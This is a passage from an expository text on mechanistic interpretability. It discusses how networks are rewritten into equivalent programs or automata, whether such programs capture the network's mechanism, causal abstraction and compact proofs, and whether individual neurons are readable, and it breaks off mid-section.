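The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number outputs, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also worked on five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average, where MIPS doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules couldn't be written with the available operators.

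They could also steer the model towards different programs for the same function. For a simulated spring, the model normally learned yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ. When they hid the two previous outputs, it learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁, which follows from the first formula if we use the same rule to replace yₜ₋₁.

### Finite automata

Recurrent networks are easiest to turn into a standard program when they have learned to recognise a regular language, which is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. The automaton has a fixed number of states, moves to its next state after reading each symbol, and accepts the string if it ends in a designated accepting state.

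Every regular language has a unique smallest automaton of this kind, apart from the names of the states. To find it, one removes unreachable states and merges any two states that no further input could tell apart. Suppose an automaton counts the 1s in a string modulo 4 and accepts if the count is even:

| State | After a 0 | After a 1 | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
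| 2 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | no |

States 0 and 2 both accept, and whatever follows, they will keep giving the same answers. The same is true of states 1 and 3. Merging each pair leaves two states, "even" and "odd". Any other automaton for this language reduces to the same two states, so this is a canonical form, and fast algorithms can find it. (The result no longer shows that the original counted to four, which matters if we care about the mechanism.)

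Even the smallest automaton for a task can be large. To recognise strings whose 20th symbol from the end is a 1, an automaton has to remember the last 20 symbols, which takes 2²⁰ (about a million) states.

The hard part is getting from the network to an automaton. On a real computer, a recurrent network is already a finite automaton, but a hidden vector of ten 32-bit numbers allows up to 2³²⁰ states. Researchers in the early 1990s, including Lee Giles and his co-workers, therefore divided the range of each hidden neuron into a few intervals, which split the hidden space into cells, and treated all hidden states in the same cell as one. They started from the network's initial state, tried each symbol, recorded which cells the network reached, and minimised the resulting automaton.

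The minimisation is exact, but the division into cells is not, because two hidden states in the same cell can behave differently later. Still, for well-trained networks on small languages, the extracted automata often reduced to the smallest correct automaton. Some classified new strings more accurately than the networks they came from. Small errors can build up in a network's hidden state over a long string, whereas an automaton returns to exactly the same state each time. An automaton that matched the network on strings of every length would have to reproduce those errors, and might need a great many states.

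In 2018, three years before they introduced RASP, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published a method that needs no fixed grid. It uses Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, which learns an automaton using two kinds of queries. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language, which the method checks by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, on which string it fails. Since this can't be settled exactly for a recurrent network in general, the method compares the proposed automaton with a coarse division of the network's hidden states and refines the division wherever it turns out to be misleading. It tests every suspected counterexample on the network. When it finds no more counterexamples, it accepts the automaton, without a proof that the automaton and the network agree on all strings. The method also found short strings that some of the networks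 misclassified despite perfect scores on their test data.

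## Whether an equivalent program describes the same mechanism

The smallest automaton for "an even number of 1s" accepts the same strings as the one that counted the 1s modulo 4, but it no longer shows that the original counted to four. Replacing a trained network with an equivalent program can lose information in the same way. This leads to the main objection to explaining networks by rewriting them:

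1. An explanation of a network should describe how the network computes its outputs.
2. A proof of equivalence establishes only which output goes with each input.
3. Two programs can agree on every input and still compute their answers in different ways.
4. An equivalent program may therefore describe a process that never takes place in the network.

One possible reply is that a chain of rewrites can provide more than a proof of equivalence. Another is that some explanations don't need to describe how the network computes.

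### Three ways to sort four numbers

Suppose a network has learned to sort the numbers 1 to 4 from any starting order. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort sorts each half and then combines the halves. A lookup table stores the answer for each of the 24 possible orders.

| Program | Intermediate lists for 4, 2, 3, 1 | Result with a broken comparison |
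|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 2, 3, 1, 4, then 2, 1, 3, 4 | 4, 1, 2, 3 |
| Merge sort | 2, 4 and 1, 3 | 1, 3, 4, 2 |
| Lookup table | none | no comparison to break |

All three programs give the same output on all 24 inputs. The last column shows what happens if the comparison between the first two positions always returns "in order". If the network works like bubble sort, someone who has only proved it equivalent to merge sort will wrongly predict the effect of this change. The programs also differ outside the 24 inputs, since bubble sort and merge sort can sort 7, 5, 9, 6 but the lookup table has no row for it.

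### Following the original values through a rewrite

A local rule keeps some values, combines others and removes the rest. If we record this at every step, we can often calculate each variable of the final program from the original activations. We can then test the program with interventions, by changing some activations in the network, making the corresponding change in the program, and checking whether the outputs still agree.

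Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe a small network that returns the larger of two positive numbers:

y₁ = ρ(x₁ − x₂)
y₂ = ρ(x₂ − x₁)
y₃ = ρ(x₁ + x₂)
z = ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

For the input (3, 1), the neurons give 2, 0 and 4, so the output is 3. Two readable programs are exactly equivalent to this network:

- *Distance program:* add the sum x₁ + x₂ to the distance |x₁ − x₂| and halve the result.
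- *Comparison program:* if x₁ ≥ x₂, return x₁, otherwise return x₂.

Both programs have variables that we can read off the neurons. The distance is y₁ + y₂, the sum is y₃, and the comparison is true exactly when y₂ = 0. Suppose we run the network on (3, 1) but set y₁ and y₂ to 5 and 0, their values for the input (7, 2). The network returns ½(5 + 0 + 4) = 4.5, and so does the distance program when its distance is set to 5. The comparison program still returns 3, because x₁ is the larger number in both inputs, so swapping in the comparison's value from (7, 2) changes nothing. The network uses the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂, whereas the comparison program uses only its sign.

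Geiger and colleagues present the comparison program as an exact abstraction of the network, but by their own definition the results of this swap should have matched. (Their formula for the comparison also tests whether y₁ ≥ 0, which is true of every ReLU output.)

For some equivalent programs, no such map exists. The networks ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) and ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1) both clip x to the range from 0 to 1. At both x = 2 and x = 3, the first network's inner neuron gives 0 and its output is 1. The second network's neuron ρ(x − 1) gives 1 at x = 2 and 2 at x = 3. No function of the first network's activations can reproduce these two values, because those activations are the same for every x above 1. Yet a chain of sound axioms connects the two networks, so a recorded derivation doesn't guarantee that a map exists.

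| Rewrite | Map from the original activations |
|---|---|
| Reorder or rescale neurons, or change the basis | complete and reversible |
| Fold two affine layers into one | complete for the variables that remain |
| Merge ρ(x) and ρ(2x) | complete, but we can no longer change one neuron without the other |
| Replace the size of a difference with its sign | gives the right value on every normal run, but can fail under swaps |
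| Replace ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) with ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1) | none for the new neuron ρ(x − 1) |
| Replace the network with a lookup table | only for inputs and outputs |

Whether removing a stable neuron is safe depends on how we proved it stable. On [0, 1], a neuron with input ρ(x) + ρ(1 − x) − 0.5 always has the value 0.5, so we can replace it with a constant. But if we take ρ(x) from a run with x = 0 and ρ(1 − x) from a run with x = 1, both are 0 and the neuron switches off, while the rewritten program still gives 0.5. Interval bounds are looser, so they justify fewer rewrites and cannot prove this neuron stable. But they allow every combination of earlier values, so any neuron they do prove stable stays stable under swaps, and rewriting it preserves more of the mechanism.

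Huang and colleagues' exact translation into D-RASP also comes with a fixed linear function that turns the program's variables back into the residual stream.

### Agreement at every step

Palumbo and colleagues require a program to match the network's intermediate results as well as its outputs. The analyst cuts the network and the program into the same number of steps. For each step, a function α translates activations into program variables, and a function γ translates variables back into activations. Four axioms must then hold for at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

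| Axiom | Requirement at step i |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | running the program up to step i gives the same variables as running the network up to step i and applying α |
| Component equivalence | the same, but the program performs only step i, starting from the network's own translated activations |
| Prefix replaceability | if the program performs all steps up to i and γ translates its result, the network finishes with its usual output |
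| Component replaceability | the same, but the program replaces only step i |

Checking components separately isn't enough, because errors can add up. If ten steps are each wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on up to 10%.

The strictness of the axioms depends on how the analyst divides the network into steps. If the whole network counts as one step, all four axioms require only that the outputs agree, so a lookup table passes. Even when the network that computes the larger of two numbers is divided into its two layers, the comparison program passes without error on whole-number inputs. This is possible because y₁, y₂ and y₃ together determine x₁ and x₂, so the translations can carry both numbers as well as the result of the comparison. Mixing values from two different inputs exposed the difference, but none of the axioms does this.

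### Agreement under interventions

Causal abstraction does mix values from different inputs. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on one input but replace some activations with those from another input, as in the swap above. They do the same with the matching variables of the program. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same output.

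Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this on a task whose input is two pairs of shapes, with three possibilities for each shape. The answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious program computes one equality for each pair and then compares the results. The researchers designed a network by hand to work this way, with four neurons for each equality. There are 81 possible inputs, so choosing one to run and one to supply a replacement value for each equality gives 81³ = 531,441 cases. The network and the program agreed in every case.

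Single neurons in a trained network usually don't line up with the program's variables, but researchers can search for a rotation of the hidden layer that aligns them. This rotation is an exact change of basis, like those used to simplify recurrent networks.

Palumbo and colleagues object that interchange intervention accuracy compares only final outputs. Two programs could pass the test even if their internal values differ in ways that the tested swaps don't reveal.

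### Rewriting the graph before the test

These standards differ in how much rewriting they allow beforehand. Palumbo and colleagues let an analyst cut the network into pieces, but the reassembled pieces must have the same syntax as the original.

Causal abstraction allows more kinds of rewriting. Geiger and colleagues treat any invertible change of variables as a redescription of the same causal system. They also allow analysts to drop variables, merge several into one, or merge some of a variable's values, as long as the result still matches the original under interventions. A sequence of exact transformations is itself an exact transformation, so the reply to the main objection can be made precise by saying that a chain of rewrites preserves the mechanism if every step has a suitable map, which requires more than equal outputs.

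In *causal scrubbing*, analysts may first replace the network's graph with any other graph that gives the same output on every input in a dataset. They then propose a simpler graph and match its nodes to parts of the rewritten one. If they claim, for example, that an activation represents only whether the first number exceeds 3, its value on an input that starts with 5 should be interchangeable with its value on an input that starts with 8. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all such replacements at once, choosing the substitute inputs at random. Parts the analysts consider irrelevant get their values from arbitrary inputs. If the explanation is right, performance should stay the same.

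The method tests the rewritten graph, so a rewrite can change the mechanism undetected. We could replace ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) with ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1), claim that the network computes how far x exceeds 1, and get a perfect score. A lookup table of the network's outputs would also be a valid starting point. An analyst who wants to explain the original network must therefore justify the initial rewrite separately, by mapping it to the original network's activations.

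Many explanations still fail the test. Redwood Research applied it to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced, and measured how much of the model's performance survived, where 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels. Their explanation of which attention heads mattered, with details of how some of them worked, retained 84 to 88%. A more detailed version that combined all their claims retained 72%. For induction heads in a two-layer model, the simple explanation described earlier retained only 35%. Allowing the heads to compare three consecutive tokens, along with other changes, raised this to 86%.

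A good score doesn't prove an explanation right. If two features always occur together in the dataset, the method can't show which one the model uses. It can also miss a part of the network that suppresses the behaviour under study.

### Why the map has to be simple

If the map from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables can be any function, finding one that fits is no evidence that the network uses that algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some invertible map aligns the two. The main assumption is that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. The activations then identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute any of the algorithm's variables from them, doing the computation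 that the explanation attributes to the network.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find such a map from limited data, but Sutter and colleagues found some. They tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Ann and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to", where the answer is "Ann". The proposed algorithm first determines which name is repeated. With flexible non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on randomly initialised models, which can't do the task.

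Simpler maps gave more informative results. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map worked almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, while maps of one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed. Linear maps came close to perfect only for the fully trained model.

Maps from a chain of rewrites have the advantage of not being fitted to data, but after many steps they can become just as complicated. In the distance program, the map is a single addition. But if calculating a variable from the activations takes as much work as running the whole program, we learn little from the map about what the network computes. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

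### When only the function matters

Some researchers want explanations not to depend on the mechanism. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) propose an axiom for attribution, which divides responsibility for an output among the input features. The axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks have identical attributions if they give the same output for every input. Training from different random starts can produce different weights for the same function, and the researchers see no reason why the credit given to an input should depend on which weights the network ends up with.

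Their example uses two equivalent networks:

f = ρ(ρ(x₁) − 1 − ρ(x₂))
g = ρ(ρ(x₁ − 1) − ρ(x₂))

At (3, 1), both networks return 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, here (0, 0), to the input, then multiplies it by the change in each feature. In both networks, the gradient is (0, 0) for the first half of the line and (1, −1) for the second, so x₁ gets 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and x₂ gets −0.5. DeepLift, an earlier method, calculates a ratio of changes at each neuron and multiplies these ratios together. It gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f, but 2 and −1 for g.

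*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) restates the axiom as requiring that attributions depend only on the mapping from inputs to outputs, and lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy it. LIME satisfies it too. Geiger and colleagues consider this a weakness, because LIME's explanations reveal nothing about what happens between input and output.

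Both sides can be right, because they have different uses in mind. A bank checking whether a credit model's decisions depend on an applicant's age needs to know only the function the model computes, and so does an engineer proving that a steering command stays within limits. For these uses, any exactly equivalent program will do, and the most readable one is the best choice.

The mechanism matters to someone who wants to edit the network, monitor its activations or predict what happens if a part fails. If we double the outgoing weight of the first neuron in f, the output at (3, 1) rises to 4, but the same edit in g gives 3. We can't predict this difference from an explanation that treats the two networks as identical. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address the logic a network uses.

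Almost everyone agrees that some differences between implementations don't matter. For example, reordering a layer's neurons changes the weight file, but the explanation of the mechanism should be the same for both versions.

### Several explanations of one network

The objection assumes that a network has one mechanism, which an explanation either describes or misses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, using two hidden layers of three neurons each so that the network was small enough to search exhaustively for explanations.

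They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two possible algorithms and searched for neurons that matched them under interchange interventions. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

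Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

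These numbers partly reflect what the criteria ignore. If a network contains two redundant parts that can each compute XOR, either one counts as a complete circuit, although the intact network uses both. An exact rewrite has to account for both. Interpreting neurons as logic gates also discards information. A neuron that computes a + b for two bits can output 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count 1 and 2 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only 2. The exact expression a + b avoids this ambiguity, but in a large network thousands of such expressions would be harder to read than a few gates.

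Even an exact rewrite leaves a choice of description, because each invertible change of basis gives another complete description of the same computation. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each is useful for prediction or control.

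### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

One can also ask whether two networks work the same way without describing how they work. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this for two models, they make variants of each by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour under study. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Activations count as similar if a linear map can turn one set into the other. If the two models share a mechanism, neither the variant nor the other model should be consistently closer. The score, called congruity, is 1 if the models can't be told apart and 0 if they always can.

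Their first test resembles the sorting example. Models had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs in RASP, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers from each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. Models from the same program had high congruity with each other. Models from different sorting programs had an average congruity of 0.43, but sorting and counting models averaged only 0.01. The method could therefore distinguish mechanisms in models with almost the same behaviour.

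*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also compares GPT-2 and Pythia models of different sizes on the task with two names. Earlier studies had found that models within each family use similar circuits but that the two families differ. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. However, two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and the paper offers only a tentative explanation.

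Scores in the middle of the range are hard to interpret. GPT-2's ordinary next-token prediction had a congruity of 0.48 with its identification of parts of speech, slightly more than two different sorting programs had with each other. To make the variants, researchers also have to know which parts of a model don't matter for the task, so they still have to find a circuit first. They could compile a program extracted from a transformer back into weights with a tool such as Tracr and compare the result with the original model, but the paper doesn't try this.

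## Measuring what a rewritten network explains

A critic could object that we can't learn anything new from an equivalent program. The weights already determine every output, so whatever follows from the rewritten network also follows from the original.

That is true for a reader with unlimited time. 8,633 equals 89 × 97, and a reader can see at once from the second form that it isn't prime, while someone who has only the first form may have to try 24 primes to find a factor. Rewriting a network helps similarly if it makes some question about the network quicker to answer. How much it helps depends on the question and the reader.

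### Four measures

Program length is the easiest thing to measure. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) collects criteria for good explanations from the philosophy of science and distinguishes three kinds of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation. Conciseness is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down, given what the reader already knows. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation, and no algorithm can compute this length in general.

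They also give a formula for the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is "hard to vary". An explanation E meets this standard if no small edit increases log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E. An extra clause is therefore worth adding only if it increases log accuracy by more than it increases complexity. Exactly equivalent programs have the same accuracy, so the criterion favours the simplest of them.

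A second measure is the length of a proof that the network has some property, such as being right on at least 95% of inputs. A third is how long a person takes to predict an output and how many mistakes they make.

The last measure is which questions become easy to answer. Adnan Darwiche and Pierre Marquis compared forms of Boolean formulas by this measure in 2002, and the table shows three of those forms. "Easy" means that a computer can answer the question in time polynomial in the formula's length, and "hard" means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

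| Form | Does any input give 1? | Do all inputs give 1? | How many inputs give 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of ORs | hard | easy | hard |
| OR of ANDs | easy | hard | hard |
| Ordered binary decision diagram | easy | easy | easy |

All three forms can represent every Boolean function, but they differ in what a reader can quickly learn from them. The decision diagram may be exponentially longer than the other two, which is a common tradeoff for making questions easier to answer.

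### Compact proofs for a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used proof length to measure how well they understood a network. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

In all the models, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 30 and 31, then 31 gets roughly three quarters of the attention.

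Each proof in the study consists of a program that reads the model's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy, and an argument that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations its program performs. The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and gets the exact accuracy.

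A much shorter proof starts with the path expansion described earlier, which is exact here because these models have no layer normalisation. We fix the last number in the input, the correct answer and one wrong answer. The correct answer's lead over the wrong one, multiplied by the total attention weight, is then a sum with one term per position. If we ignore the small effects of position, each term depends only on the number at that position.

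Suppose that in the input 5, 9, 2, 3, the 5 adds −3 to the lead, the 9 adds 10, the 2 adds 1 and the 3 adds −1, for a total of 7. The simpler inputs 5, 9, 5, 3 and 2, 9, 2, 3 have totals of 3 and 11, and 7 is halfway between them. If the model is right on both simpler inputs, it must therefore be right on the mixed one too. This means the proof needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, of which there are about 64³ combinations. To account for position, it assumes the least favourable order. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

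Even shorter proofs avoid looping over combinations of three numbers, which requires the explanation of how the model works. Because attention depends mainly on a number's size, a proof can group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case in the group each time.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
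| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 2²² (4 million) | 2¹² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick below | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ | 34.9% |

"Unexplained dimensions" are the free numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof is right about the model's structure. The brute-force proof assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers in total. The cubic proof leaves little more than three tables of 64 × 64 entries.

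The averaging trick addresses a common reason that proofs give weak bounds. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of f + g, where both depend on y. If y = 0, f is 10 and g is 0, and if y = 1, f is 0 and g is 10. The sum is always 10, but minimising f and g separately gives a bound of 0, because it uses a different y for each. Moving the average effect of y from g into f before minimising avoids most of this loss, and it doubles the bound in the table.

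The exact expansion accounts for most of the reduction in computation in these proofs. Together with the argument about simpler inputs, it cuts the number of operations by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The later approximations reduce the number of operations by at most another factor of 16 and lower the bound by at least 25 points.

### Small errors that add up

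The strongest pattern in the table of attention scores is that attention grows with the size of the number. It is about 600 times as strong as the next pattern, so a proof can use it alone and put a limit on the rest that takes little computation. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for models in which this pattern was more dominant, so the tightness of the bound also reflects how faithful the explanation is.

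But the table is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to allow in the proof for all the small errors this left to reinforce each other. That made the limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became worthless.

For example, if 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 100. To rule out the worst case, a proof must show why the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. They suggest settling for heuristic estimates of the typical case instead of guarantees. An exact rewrite avoids the problem only by keeping all the leftover terms, which makes the program long.

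### Modular addition and permutations

Two follow-ups applied the method to networks with ReLU neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied one-layer transformers that add two numbers a and b modulo 59. Earlier researchers had found that such models represent numbers as points on circles, but treated the MLP as a black box.

Yip and colleagues found that each of its 512 neurons has a main frequency k and an angle φ. Apart from a factor that all the neurons of one frequency share, a neuron computes ρ(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) and adds it to the score of each possible answer c with weight cos(kc + 2φ). The angles are spread almost evenly round the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

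∫ ρ(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The right side is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59, which is the correct answer. Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve.

The standard theory of approximating integrals with rectangles then gives an upper limit on the error without running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. In the main model, the true error was 3 to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the proved limit was 48 to 70%. The limit is much higher than the true error because nobody knows how to calculate, using little compute, how the rectangles' errors cancel. Still, any limit below 100% shows that the explanation accounts for some of what the MLP does. Every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights in only 100 of 151 models trained from different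 random starts.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks combine two rearrangements of five objects, x and y, into the single rearrangement x⋆y. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs. One earlier paper had explained such networks through matrices that represent the rearrangements, another through families of rearrangements called cosets. Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation that includes parts of both, and turned it into a proof:

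1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which its correct answer beats all others. If the explanation holds, the score of an answer z depends only on x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹, so the margin is the same for every pair and one run is enough.
3. For each pair, limit how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

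The same steps could turn any approximate rewrite into a guarantee about the original network.

Across 100 trained models, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the models but gave no guarantee for about half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the models without a guarantee deviated from the explanation. For example, some lacked neurons that it requires.

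The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every model. Experiments that change a model's activations had seemed to support the explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a model that they knew didn't work that way. They are also cautious about the 0% bound, because an informal explanation has to be translated into a proof, and a bad bound may only mean that the translation was too pessimistic. A loose bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a tight bound is good evidence for one.

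Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they test several virtues of an explanation at once. The main obstacle has been that researchers had to write a new proof by hand for every task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to avoid this in principle, with a general recipe that turns any crosscoder into a proof about its model. A crosscoder is a network that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features.

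On a 33-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, the bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but made the crosscoder about 20% worse at reproducing the activations.

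### Tests with human readers

Proof length measures how easily a computer can check a program. The best evidence on whether a rewrite also helps people comes from software decompilation.

In *Helping Johnny to Analyze Malware* (2016), Khaled Yakdan and colleagues presented DREAM++, a decompiler that makes its output more readable without changing what the code does. It simplifies expressions, rearranges branches and loops, and names variables according to how the code uses them. The researchers gave 21 students and nine professional malware analysts six tasks based on real malware, such as working out what a routine for generating internet domain names does. Participants solved three times as many tasks with DREAM++ as with Hex-Rays, the leading commercial decompiler, and twice as many as with DREAM, the version without the readability changes.

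All three decompilers started from the same machine code, so the form of DREAM++'s output explains why people solved more tasks with it.

The result only partly applies to neural networks. People wrote the malware in a programming language, so it had loops and meaningful variables to recover. The code also calls operating-system functions with known names, which suggest names for the variables around them. In a transformer, only the input and output tokens provide similar clues. Small networks trained on algorithmic tasks are the closest match to the malware. A similar study, which nobody seems to have done, could compare the short D-RASP programs described earlier with the full translations of such networks.

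A program that helps people simulate a network may not help them find its errors, so the choice of test matters. In experiments, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed about 3,800 people simple statistical models that predict apartment prices. People were better at predicting a model's output when it used only two features and its formula was visible. But people who could see a model's formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because the extra information distracted them.

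### Short formulas and named variables

Length and legibility often go together, since nobody can read 16 million lines. But among short programs, the shortest may be the hardest to understand. Both of these programs determine whether a year is a leap year:

```
y % (16 if y % 25 == 0 else 4) == 0
```

```
divisible_by_4 = year % 4 == 0
is_century = year % 100 == 0
divisible_by_400 = year % 400 == 0
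leap = divisible_by_4 and (not is_century or divisible_by_400)
```

The two programs agree for every whole number. The first is shorter because a multiple of 25 that is also a multiple of 16 must be a multiple of 400. Readers can use either program to check that 1900 was not a leap year. But they need the second program to see what would change if we dropped the exception for years like 2000. There, we would delete "or divisible_by_400".

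Names make a program longer, but readers can work faster with them. In a 2017 experiment by Johannes Hofmeister and colleagues, 72 professional programmers found errors in short pieces of code 19% faster on average when the variable names were whole words rather than single letters or abbreviations.

The definition of conciseness above partly explains this, because it measures length relative to what the reader already knows. The core of the Jane Street network takes one word to describe to someone who knows MD5, and many lines to anyone else. A compiler's cost function doesn't account for what the reader knows. One could add a dictionary of known concepts and give them little weight in the cost function, but then the choice of dictionary would largely determine which program is selected.

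A proof of equivalence doesn't check the names either. If we swapped `is_century` and `divisible_by_400` throughout the program, it would still be correct but would mislead anyone who read it.

### Can we name individual neurons?

The variables a rewritten network should keep depend on which ones people can name. In an MLP, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so an exact rewrite usually has to keep the neurons as they are. Many researchers believed neurons were unreadable because each responds to several unrelated things, so they replaced the neurons with learned features, which introduces errors.

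These errors can be serious. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced single words with synonyms and compared the 20 most active features before and after. With one sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, the two sets overlapped by only 37% on average (the features in both sets as a share of those in either). Some of this instability comes from the model itself, since 21% of the substitutions also changed its next-token prediction. But they also proved limits on how far the learned replacements could differ from the original layers. These limits and the largest errors they could find both grew in later layers.

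In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the neurons were already readable. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Jobs that seem unrelated often turn out to be connected. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself".

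The essay calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the hypothesis little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

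More systematic evidence followed in November, when *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, tested a model with 35 billion parameters. Setting the weakest 92% of neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons. In a fairly easy test, another model used these descriptions to distinguish text on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

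Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two inputs with little in common, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the token "John". Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

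If these findings hold up, an exact program can keep the original neurons as its variables and give most of them sensible names, but it would still be very long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token when loss is allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Leaving out the remaining neurons is pruning, so an exact program would have to include them too. The names are also only summaries, because a neuron called "John" has a precise activation for every other text as well, and the exact program uses all of these values.

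### Programs that can't be made readable

Some programs have a readable equivalent that nobody can find in a reasonable time, if the standard assumptions of cryptography are correct. Consider two ways to check a password:

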